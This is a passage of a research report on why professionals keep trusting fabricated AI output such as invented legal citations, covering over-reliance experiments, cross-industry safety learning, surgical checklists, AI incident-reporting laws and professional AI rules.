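*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. A warning beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the false claims afterwards reduced the article's influence, and combining the correction with the earlier warning removed it entirely. This is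 of limited help to a lawyer or an editor, because someone has to find an error before anyone can correct it.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested an explanation longer than a line of text. They gave 19 Estonian pupils in their last year of school a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of real hallucinations. Another 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then tried eight mathematical puzzles meant for children about four years younger, with no time limit. Each puzzle came with ChatGPT's real answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four.

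The pupils who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, and the others accepted 55.9%. With 36 pupils, this difference could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true effect between a fall of 27 percentage points and a rise of 13. So the experiment doesn't show that such texts are useless. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier study in which a five-minute text reduced reliance on bad AI advice.

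More worryingly, pupils who had read the full text rejected 36.8% of ChatGPT's correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Puppart and Aru doubt that the text had made pupils generally distrustful, because distrust should have led them to reject more wrong answers as well. But the pupils did reject slightly more wrong answers, and the sample is too small to rule out distrust. If distrust is the explanation, the text made pupils more sceptical without teaching them to tell good answers from bad ones. Professionals who react to a scandal in the same way might give up useful tools and still miss errors in the output they accept.

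### Payment and feedback

Incentives might change what people check even when information doesn't. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people in total. They used questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

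Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people scored 25 percentage points higher than a group without one, and when it was wrong, they scored 15 points lower. Consulting it also made them more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the software's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

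In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
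| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly on a question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only questions on which people consulted the chatbot. Unlike the Estonian pupils, the people with payment and feedback became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rejecting more of the wrong answers and accepting more of the right ones. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers they saw, and they did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot.

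Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Professionals have plenty of reasons to be right, but few get feedback like this. A lawyer may hear about a false citation weeks after filing it, and a clinician may never hear about a false sentence in a note. Professionals who get caught are the exception, which fits the tentative finding that few sanctioned lawyers appear twice in Charlotin's list.

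### Why people who know still don't check

Some of the Boston students blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a deadline. People at work make the same complaint. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025) mentions a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft and researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Cambridge. Kelley and colleagues report that those workers named lack of time as one barrier to critical thinking.

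Hurry can't be the whole explanation. The Estonian pupils had as long as they liked and accepted about half of the wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per question. The limit made everyone less accurate, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit. However, checking in these experiments meant thinking again about a short puzzle. To check a citation, a lawyer has to leave the draft, find the case and read it, and a deadline probably discourages that much more.

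Earlier correct answers are another likely cause, because people save effort by not checking a tool that is usually right. In the test of ChatGPT's legal drafting by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 1.23% of citations were false for the best model and 6.57% for a later one. If false citations occur at random, a lawyer who looks up the first ten will find nothing wrong 88% of the time at the lower rate and 51% at the higher one. False citations tend to cluster in a few documents, so the true figures are probably higher. Many careful users will therefore conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time. None of the experiments here varied how often the chatbot had been right before, so nobody has measured how much this matters for checking citations.

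People also trust AI for some jobs more than for others. Several Boston students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics when they arrived, and the study's co-author Chi Vu wrote that competing pressures and this kind of trust had "overridden" the warning. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust in AI were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow it. This explanation also fits the State Farm lawyer and the scientists who had Copilot format their references. They could have believed the reports of chatbots inventing sources and still not have expected it from a legal platform or in a clerical task.

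Of these three causes, trust in the tool for a particular task has the most direct support, although that support comes from self-reports and correlations. The fourth possibility is that people did not see that the lesson applied to them, a problem psychologists studied long before chatbots.

### The fortress and the tumour

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thinks of it without help.

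In one experiment, students first read three stories in what they thought was a memory test, and then got the tumour problem. Two of the stories were irrelevant. The third was about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode if a large force passes, so the general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The same approach solves the doctor's problem, but only 20% of the students found the solution. When the experimenters told another group that one of the stories might help, 92% found it.

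Nearly everyone could use the lesson, but few thought to use it until somebody told them it was relevant. The students had read the story minutes earlier, whereas a doctor may have read about *Mata* two years ago.

"Lawyers cited fake cases" is a lesson about lawyers, courts and cases, none of which a hospital doctor sees when reviewing an AI scribe's note. In both situations, software has produced a specific detail that looks as if it came from a source, and only the source can show whether it did. A doctor who has learned the lesson in that form has a better chance of recognising the problem in a patient's file. In further experiments, published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak found that people who had compared two analogous stories from different settings were more likely to find the solution to a similar problem unprompted than people who had read one. By the same reasoning, the lawyers' cases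 and the Chicago book list together should teach more than either does alone.

The comparison is imperfect. Fortresses and tumours have nothing visible in common, but a lawyer and a doctor may both be using ChatGPT, and the shared name should make the connection easier to see. The lesson should be hardest to recognise when the tool looks different, such as a scribe, a search engine or a program that formats references. Several of the professionals who erred long after *Mata* were using AI for something other than finding sources.

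The other weakness is that using the general's trick took the students no effort once they had thought of it, while checking takes work. The Boston students who did the mathematics problems already had the equivalent of the experimenters' hint, because the warning was about mathematics, and most of them still didn't check. Someone in another profession has to see that the lesson applies and then take the time to check, and can fail at either point.

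None of the 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues tests whether a failure in one profession changes what people check in another. A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could show some doctors a news story about *Mata*, others the same story with a sentence explaining what it means for clinical tools, others a medical case, and the rest nothing. All the doctors would then use an assistant that gives both real and false references, and the researchers would record which doctors opened the references. The difference between the first two groups would show how much explaining the story's relevance affects checking.

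### From students to professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers solving puzzles with little at stake. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes this limitation in its own tasks and recommends studying medical diagnosis, legal analysis and financial forecasting instead. Professionals know their subject and can lose a licence or harm a patient, so they might well be harder to mislead.

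Some evidence supports this. The medical students, working in their own field, kept their diagnosis about 85% of the time when ChatGPT disagreed. But they had committed to an answer before they saw the chatbot's, whereas professionals who ask an AI tool for a draft see its version first, as the Estonian pupils did. Puppart and Aru also cite a study in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely as those who were extremely familiar with it to choose a treatment that matched the software's recommendation. Learning about machine learning may make clinicians less likely to follow the software, or the clinicians who learn about it may already differ from those who don't.

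The most relevant trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including on evaluating its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of doctors in each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

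Doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with sound ones. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so the training may have prevented a bigger drop. But qualified doctors remained vulnerable to errors in their own field even after 20 hours of training, which is far more than a warning or a news story.

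High stakes may not be enough protection either. In simulated drone strikes, participants classified people in images as civilians or enemies and then decided whether to fire a missile. Scientific American reports that their first judgements were mostly accurate, but that they changed most of the ones a robot disagreed with, even though its feedback was random. The researchers showed them images of innocent civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The participants were not soldiers and no one was in danger, but they appear to have taken the task seriously.

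Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a similar test with consultants in a field experiment included in the review by Blanchard and colleagues. They gave staff of Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and had also received a short training in how to write prompts. The training may have made the consultants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

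## Do organisations learn from failures in other industries?

An organisation can learn from a failure that some of its members never hear about. If a hospital changes a procedure because its managers read about a fined lawyer, doctors who never saw the story will work differently too. Management researchers were studying such changes long before chatbots, and safety specialists have deliberately transferred methods between industries, most famously from aviation to medicine. The results are mixed, but they give some idea of what a hospital or newspaper would need to learn from AI failures in court.

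### Banks and rockets

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks, or institutions in a neighbouring industry, had failed or nearly failed. The neighbouring industry was thrifts, which take savings and mostly lend money for homes. Failures and near-failures of local banks and thrifts improved a bank's chances of survival more than those farther away. Near-failures of other banks helped more than their failures did, while failures and near-failures of thrifts had the same effect.

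Kim and Miner interpret the local advantage as a sign that lessons are worth more when they are easy to access and apply. Local failures could also help surviving banks by sending them the closed bank's customers, but that wouldn't explain the value of near-failures, since those banks stayed open. The study is good evidence that lessons can cross between very similar industries. Banks and thrifts take deposits from the same people in the same towns, while a law firm and a hospital have much less in common.

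In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations around the world that launch vehicles into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes. The organisations also forgot the lessons of failure more slowly, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). The university says failures in spaceflight are hard to conceal, which is also true of failures in court filings, but few false briefs are investigated as thoroughly as a lost spacecraft. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

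The rocket study compares failure with success, so it doesn't tell us much about whether organisations learn from someone else's failure. Even its main result may be partly a statistical artefact. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports a simulation of organisations that learned nothing, in which the standard statistical method still produced strong evidence of learning.

Comparing each firm's results with its own average can make chance look like learning from failure. Suppose that several firms each launch four rockets, that every launch has an even chance of success, and that nobody learns anything. Among firms with two failures in total, those whose first launch failed had one failure in their other three launches, while those whose first launch succeeded had two. Firms that failed early therefore seem to do better afterwards. When the same researchers applied improved methods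 to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. Kim and Miner's result is less exposed to this error because it links a bank's survival to the troubles of other institutions, not to its own record.

### Who bothers to find out?

An organisation can learn from another's failure only if someone looks into it. Klassen and Hora (2013) tested what makes risk managers want to do so. They gave managers descriptions of an operational loss at another firm, randomly varied the details, and measured how much the managers wanted to find out its cause. Managers were more interested if the other firm's operations seemed similar to their own and, to a lesser extent, if it was a market leader. The experiment measured only their interest, so it can't show whether any firm would have changed its procedures.

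Whether managers learn from another firm's failure depends on how similar they think that firm is, and they have to judge this before they know the cause. A hospital's risk manager who reads that a New York lawyer cited fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca* will probably see a very different operation and look no further. The details that would make the case look familiar, such as the lawyer working from excerpts without the full text, are in the judge's opinion, which the manager has no reason to read. Mitsuhashi (2012) makes the related point in *Almost identical experience biases in vicarious learning* that managers can pay attention to only some of the events around them and pick the salient ones. *Mata v. Avianca* was salient, but people outside law probably noticed it as a funny story about lawyers.

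### "That was careless lawyers using a consumer chatbot"

People can also look into a failure and then explain it away, which Richard Cook and David Woods call "distancing through differencing". *Distancing Through Differencing* describes a chemical fire that broke out during maintenance at a large high-technology factory and was put out automatically by safety systems. Managers, safety officers and workers had taken a narrow view of an earlier incident, concentrating on real and imagined differences between their own circumstances and the place and people involved. The organisation was well run by almost any standard, and that may be part of the problem, since people at a good organisation find it easy to believe that they are different.

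ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide by a European association of safety specialists, gives a typical response to accidents elsewhere as "that couldn't happen to us; we operate differently". It says that information about accidents spreads poorly between sites of one firm, less well between firms, and least well between industries. Even the nuclear industry, which has international bodies for sharing such information, has missed warnings from other plants. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had precursors at a Swiss plant in 1974 and an American one in 1977.

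A professional who says "that was careless lawyers using a consumer chatbot" is relying on three differences that only partly hold. Carelessness played a part, since Steven Schwartz ignored his own failed search for a case, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial were misled by faulty recommendations despite 20 hours of training. The people caught since then are not only lawyers, and include an expert on misinformation, a former newspaper editor and a team of scientists. American court orders also name AI products from Westlaw and Lexis, as well as consumer chatbots.

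A good way to judge whether a difference between industries matters is to ask whether it would have prevented the error. A journal whose staff look up every reference before accepting a paper has a safeguard that Schwartz's firm lacked. A newspaper's editors don't provide that protection if they improve the prose without checking the quotations. A hospital can truthfully say that its AI scribe works from a recording and doesn't have to supply sources, but the scribe can still document an examination that never took place.

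### Failures with the same shape

In *General organisational learning*, Brian Toft and Simon Reynolds (2005) look instead for what failures have in common, using the term organisational isomorphism, from the Greek for "same shape". Their goal is "active foresight", which means foreseeing the possible causes of a disaster and acting to remove them.

Toft's list of ways a lesson can transfer appears in *An organisation with a memory* (2000), a British government report on how the National Health Service (NHS) could learn from its mistakes. Each of these ways has examples in the use of AI.

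| What the two failures share | Example from AI use |
|---|---|
| Different events create the same hazard | A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and scientists ask one to format references they already have. Both end up with references that nobody has opened. |
| Organisations in the same business have similar experiences | Wired and Business Insider both publish articles by the false freelancer "Margaux Blanchard". |
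| Organisations in different businesses use the same tools | ChatGPT invents cases for a legal brief and quotations for a book about truth. |
| Parts of one large organisation work alike | Deloitte's Australian and Canadian firms both deliver government reports with false references. |

The row on shared tools matters most for one profession learning from another. If *Mata* is described as a case in which no step in the work required anyone to open the source, a hospital or a ministry can check whether it has the same gap. A narrower description would limit the case to lawyers, and a broader one, such as "people trusted something they shouldn't have", would apply to everyone but give no guidance on what to do.

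Looking for similarities between failures can mislead. *An organisation with a memory* warns that failures which look alike can have underlying differences, and that people may concentrate on a well-defined hazard while missing more serious ones. Fabricated citations could easily distract people from misrepresented sources, which are harder to define and catch. People looking for similarities may also find them too readily. Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, in *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, found similar organisational and cultural weaknesses behind twelve disasters in different industries. The finding would be more convincing with a comparison group, because organisations that never had a disaster may have many of the same weaknesses.

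Sometimes a lesson doesn't apply at first but does later. In the 1970s, British Rail learned from a fire on a train from Glasgow to London that storing bed linen against an electric heater was dangerous. Apparently nobody told the Western Region, whose sleeping cars had steam heating. Nobody mentioned the fire when the region's cars were later converted to electric heating, either. In July 1978, linen caught fire in a sleeping car at Taunton and 12 passengers died.

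An office that used no generative AI in 2023 could reasonably have ignored *Mata*. Ignoring it becomes dangerous when a supplier adds a text generator to the office's search engine or records system, possibly without anyone deciding to start using AI. When the office's software changes, someone needs to revisit the lessons it had dismissed as irrelevant.

### What medicine took from aviation

The most thorough attempt to move safety lessons between industries began with aviation's system for reporting incidents. The NHS report *An organisation with a memory* described it as probably the best-developed system of its kind. Airlines and regulators investigate accidents and require reports of many lesser events. An independent body collects confidential reports of human error and removes the names. British Airways, among others, promised staff that it wouldn't pursue anyone for an honest mistake.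 For each fatal accident, the system received reports of about 10 other accidents, 30 serious incidents and 600 lesser ones, so most of what aviation learned came from events in which nobody died, near misses that the report calls "a free lesson".

Aviation didn't always do this well. In 1989 British Airways had 47 filing cabinets full of past investigations, and its safety manager said that it would have taken an army of staff to find any trends in them. The airline then built a system that people could analyse.

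Healthcare copied incident reporting from other industries more successfully than incident analysis. Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, write that England's national system was collecting over two million incident reports a year, and conclude that reporting had become almost an end in itself. In industries such as nuclear power, trained investigators work on incidents full time, keep their work apart from any process that assigns blame, and often recommend changes to equipment. Many hospitals had little of this expertise, and their investigations got mixed up with arguments about who was at fault.

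Both had worked for England's new healthcare investigation branch, so they had a stake in the argument that medicine needed more investigators rather than more forms. However, the ESReDA guide supports them. It lists fear of reprisals, worry about lawsuits and the feeling that reports disappear into a "black hole" among the reasons people stop reporting. Circulating a warning may not be enough either. *An organisation with a memory* describes a patient who died after staff washed out her urinary tract with plain water instead of a special fluid. The details went to all relevant hospitals, but within a few months another hospital 30 miles away nearly made the same mistake. The surgeon there pointed out that the bags looked identical from a distance.

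More than two decades of such efforts haven't made medicine resemble aviation. *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare* (2026), a review of national programmes in several rich countries, found that only the Dutch programme was explicitly based on the approach used in high-risk industries and had some long-term evidence of safer care. The other countries borrowed less systematically. The review relied heavily on official documents, many of which set out aspirations, so it is better evidence of what governments intended than of what hospitals did.

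The NHS went to aviation for a method because of deaths among its own patients, including one whose doctor injected a cancer drug into the spine instead of a vein, and not because an air crash had alarmed it. Strictly speaking, this hardly counts as learning from another industry's failures. But it may be more common for lessons to cross over this way, with a profession failing by itself and then copying another's remedy.

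There are clearer cases of one industry's failure changing another. According to the ESReDA guide, the US Chemical Safety Board adopted the investigation method that the Columbia inquiry had developed, and the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 led several other industries to review what natural hazards could do to their plants. Both accidents were enormous and had long public inquiries, and the people who responded were full-time safety specialists.

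### The surgical checklist

The best data on whether a borrowed practice works come from checklists. Pilots had used them for decades before surgeons adopted a 19-item version to improve communication in the operating theatre and make care more consistent. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Almost all of Ontario's hospitals then adopted checklists. At 101 of them, *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared 109,341 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after.

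| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Patients with complications | 11% | 7% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, a highly significant result. In Ontario they fell by about a twelfth, which could be chance. The Ontario data fit anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. So the Ontario study rules out a benefit from the checklist as large as in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller one. If the checklist caused the fall in Ontario, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

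Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted that Ontario's surgical teams were really using the checklist. Hospitals had reported their own compliance, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* takes its title from this objection. A team can tick all 19 boxes without having the conversations they are meant to record. But the early study found a large improvement even though its teams didn't complete every item, so poor compliance is unlikely to be the full explanation.

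Three months may also have been too short. The organisers of a later programme in South Carolina thought the checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* describes their twelve-part programme for introducing it in the state's hospitals, with clinical and executive leaders at each hospital. Participation was voluntary, whereas Ontario had made checklists compulsory.

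Macrae and Stewart add that airlines first build teams that work well, through standard ways of speaking and regular practice for emergencies, and then give them a checklist. Hospitals often hoped that the checklist would create the team. Adding team training doesn't guarantee better results, though. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, includes an American study in which staff also received team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths were 0.9% before and 1% after. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but no other type of surgery showed a significant change, so this one improvement may be due to chance.

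The early study may have overstated the benefit. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so other improvements in the meantime, including any from the extra attention of being in an international trial, would have made the checklist look more effective. Its patients also died about twice as often as Ontario's at the start, which left more room for improvement. The review's title fairly summarises the wider evidence, which is that borrowed checklists sometimes help and the effect seems to depend on how a hospital introduces them. A box that authors tick to confirm they have checked each reference could also help only sometimes, depending on how it is introduced.

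### What do professional users of AI have?

Three conditions recur in these cases: people can report mistakes without fear of punishment, someone is paid to analyse the reports, and the lesson leads to a practice specific enough to copy.

Professionals who use AI mostly have no protection from punishment when they report a failure. In law, a failure usually becomes public because a judge is deciding whether to punish it. Judges tend to go easier on lawyers who confess promptly, but only after the failure has been exposed. A lawyer who finds three invented cases the night before filing has no obvious place to report them and good reasons to keep quiet. A reporter who has seen a colleague lose a job over false quotations is in the same position. The AI Incident Database accepts only failures that already have a public source. The professions therefore record the equivalent of aviation's crashes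 but not of its many lesser reports.

Near misses can also teach the wrong lesson if no one analyses them. Foam had broken off on earlier space shuttle flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to regard this as normal before foam fatally damaged Columbia. A doctor who corrects a wrong drug in an AI scribe's note might similarly conclude that the review process works, even though a colleague has signed a note containing the same error.

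Analysis of failures is better organised in medicine than elsewhere. England's patient-safety investigator has a paid staff, is looking into AI scribes, and works separately from anyone who assigns blame. Elsewhere, Damien Charlotin's list and the AI Incident Database each depend heavily on one person. They describe what happened very well, but nobody has the job of taking each lesson to the professions that could use it. That job may matter more than the database. *Factors influencing vicarious learning mechanism effectiveness within organizations* (2013), based on 39 interviews and 582 survey responses, found that people's use of lessons they hadn't asked for depended on how useful the information was and on what human intermediaries did with it. Klassen and Hora likewise suggest that trade organisations could help spread lessons.

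Having a specific practice is the easiest condition to meet, at least for references. "Open every cited source" is clearer than most items on a surgical checklist. A rule from aviation could refine it. Macrae and Stewart note that on certain operations with some twin-engined aircraft, one engineer may not do the same maintenance task on both engines, in case the engineer makes the same mistake twice. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real. A rule that whatever produced a reference can't also check it would have ruled this out, and would suit a hospital or newsroom equally well. For clinical notes, the instruction to "review the draft" is still vague.

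Any firm or hospital could ask itself a question from the ESReDA guide, which is whether people can name a recent incident elsewhere that led them to change a procedure. Hardly any of the organisations whose AI failures became public have named such an incident.

### What the new reporting laws cover

Governments have begun to require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report incidents. These rules do not cover the professionals who use the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers only four situations: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50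 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

An invented legal precedent falls far below these thresholds, and so does a wrong drug in one patient's file, even if the patient dies. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, which includes serious harm to one person's health. But it puts the main duty on suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk, and a general chatbot used by a lawyer isn't normally one of them.

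California's law has some of the features that worked in aviation. It exempts the reports from public-records requests and requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year. A similar arrangement for lawyers, editors and doctors could use existing technology, but it would need a body that professionals trust not to pass their names to a court, an employer or a licensing board. Each profession currently relies largely on these institutions to hear about its mistakes.

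## Which rules and checking tools have spread between professions, and do they work?

Under the best-known professional rules on AI, a human is responsible for whatever a chatbot produces, but the rules differ on what that person must do about it. Most are vaguer than "open every cited source", an instruction that would suit a law firm, a journal and a newsroom equally well.

### What the main rules ask for

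In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing conduct rules to generative AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, had issued a position on 13 February 2023 that mainly addressed whether an AI tool could be an author (COPE, 2023). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). The Associated Press rules in the table are those Barrett set out in August 2023.

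| | Who is responsible | What to disclose | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association | The lawyer | AI use, to a client who asks or whose significant decisions depend on the output, and to courts that require it | An "appropriate degree" of review, depending on the tool and the task; all analysis and citations before they reach a court |
| COPE | The authors, "fully" | Which tool they used and how, in the methods section | Nothing specific |
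| ICMJE | The human authors | Which tool they used and for what, in the cover letter and the article | The output, which they should "carefully review and edit"; full citations for quoted material |
| Associated Press | The journalist | Nothing about AI text; a label on AI images that are themselves the news | AI output, as "unvetted source material" |

An author can follow the medical editors' instruction in ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* to carefully review and edit a text, and still not notice an invented reference. Peter LoDuca read the *Mata* brief for flow and grammar and found nothing wrong. The committee's older advice on references, which has nothing to do with AI, is more useful because it tells authors to verify references against an electronic source such as PubMed or against print copies of the originals. Some journals now warn about invented references directly. Royal Society's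 *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* warns of "references which do not exist" and makes authors responsible for the correctness of everything they submit. But Yin et al. (2025), who studied the AI guidelines of medical journals, still call for more specific recommendations.

The bar association's opinion lets the amount of checking vary, except for court filings. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts need not reread every contract that it summarises. That is reasonable when there are many contracts, but it relies on lawyers knowing what they have tested, and the State Farm lawyer was wrong about what her software did.

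The Associated Press gives the most practical guidance on material from outside. It tells staff to look for an image's original source, search for earlier copies and see whether trusted outlets have similar reports. Staff must not use material if they have any doubt about it. These steps would expose a faked photograph more easily than a false quotation.

The agency has since allowed more uses of AI. According to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, it began experimenting with AI translations of its stories into Spanish, which staff edit before publication. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that since July journalists may also use AI for early research, transcription and document summaries, if a journalist reviews all the output. AI summaries led to the errors by Peter Vandermeersch and the New York Times, so the agency now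 depends on that review to catch paraphrases presented as quotations. After its own failure, Ars Technica published a rule that keeps AI summaries out of anything its reporters attribute to a named source.

### Copied wording or the same old duty?

Copying usually leaves traces, such as a phrase that fits the original setting better than the new one, and publishing has many examples. COPE says it is joining WAME, the medical editors' association, and the JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, in ruling out AI authors. AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* then adopted COPE's statement for the society's mathematics journals. ASME's *Authorship and AI Tools* did the same for mechanical engineering, including the instruction to disclose AI use in the "Materials and Methods (or similar section)" and the point that software can't manage copyright agreements.

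So a rule that medical editors adopted in early 2023 spread to mathematics and engineering through COPE, to which publishers in all these fields belong. But the editors were responding to papers that named ChatGPT as a co-author, and COPE published its statement before the lawyers in *Mata* filed their brief.

The rules show no trace of borrowing between professions. The bar association reasons from its model rules of conduct and from earlier opinions on matters such as outsourcing. The medical editors start from their own definition of authorship, which requires someone who can be responsible for the work. Barrett refers to the news agency's statement of news values. The editors and the news agency mention no other profession's failure as a reason for their rules. The three groups most likely reached the same conclusion because their older rules already held lawyers, scientists and reporters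 responsible for work they sign.

The two most similar rules are judges' orders that lawyers certify their use of AI and journals' requirements that authors disclose theirs. Journals cannot have copied the courts, because WAME and COPE had both asked for disclosure by mid-February 2023 and Judge Starr did not issue the first court order until 30 May. Starr also wanted lawyers to confirm that a human had checked any AI text, whereas an author can truthfully disclose using ChatGPT without having checked its output.

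The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such a certificate and decided that it added too little. In November 2023 it proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed its output for accuracy. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 after reading the public's comments. It reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings, and warned that "I used AI" would not be an excuse.

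### Do the rules change anything?

The largest study of journal rules, by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in March 2026. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals and estimated from the wording of 5.2 million papers how much of the writing had AI help. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and most of those policies required disclosure. AI-assisted writing rose steeply in journals with and without a policy, with no significant difference between them. He and Bu examined the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which 76 disclosed any use of AI.

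This is strong evidence that the policies did not limit AI use and that authors mostly ignored the duty to disclose. He and Bu did not count false references, so their results don't show whether the policies reduced them. In the formula from the start of the report, they measured the share of documents that people draft with AI, but a good rule might instead increase the share of errors that authors catch. Two journals with identical AI use could therefore have very different numbers of invented citations. Comparing the journals' reference lists would settle this, and it is feasible because Zhao and colleagues have already matched millions of references and the journals' policies are public.

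Authors disclose AI use somewhat more often when a journal asks about it at submission. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed AI use, and notes that the true share is probably higher. In the JAMA Network's journals, 68% of those who disclosed had used AI to correct or polish their language. Other researchers estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. The figures cover different journals and years, but a gap that wide means that most users don't disclose it.

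So few authors disclose AI use that an editor who relied on disclosure to decide which reference lists to check would miss nearly all the risky papers and spend the time on the most honest authors. Several ethicists who held in 2023 that authors should have to disclose AI help with writing have since changed their minds. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, argue that the usual reasons for disclosure don't hold for writing help. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE), in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), allows journals to treat language editing like a spell checker, which nobody declares, but strongly recommends disclosing other uses.

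A certificate of checking requires more than disclosure does, but authors can sign one in good faith and still be wrong. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental journal's article about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. It cited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who didn't recognise the reference. The title resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as Nature and its DOI did not lead to his work. One of the article's authors said that ChatGPT had helped to find references, that the team had verified all of them, and that this one had slipped in during drafting. A signed certificate would not have prevented the error, because the team believed it had checked the references.

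It is hard to tell from court records whether certificates have helped. A judge who requires one is probably also more alert to fakes, and so may catch more of them even if lawyers file fewer. The Fifth Circuit, which did not require a certificate, was still finding AI errors in briefs in 2026, but so were courts that did. The Ontario surgical checklist suggests that a form may not help if people can complete it without doing the work behind it.

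### How a reference checker works

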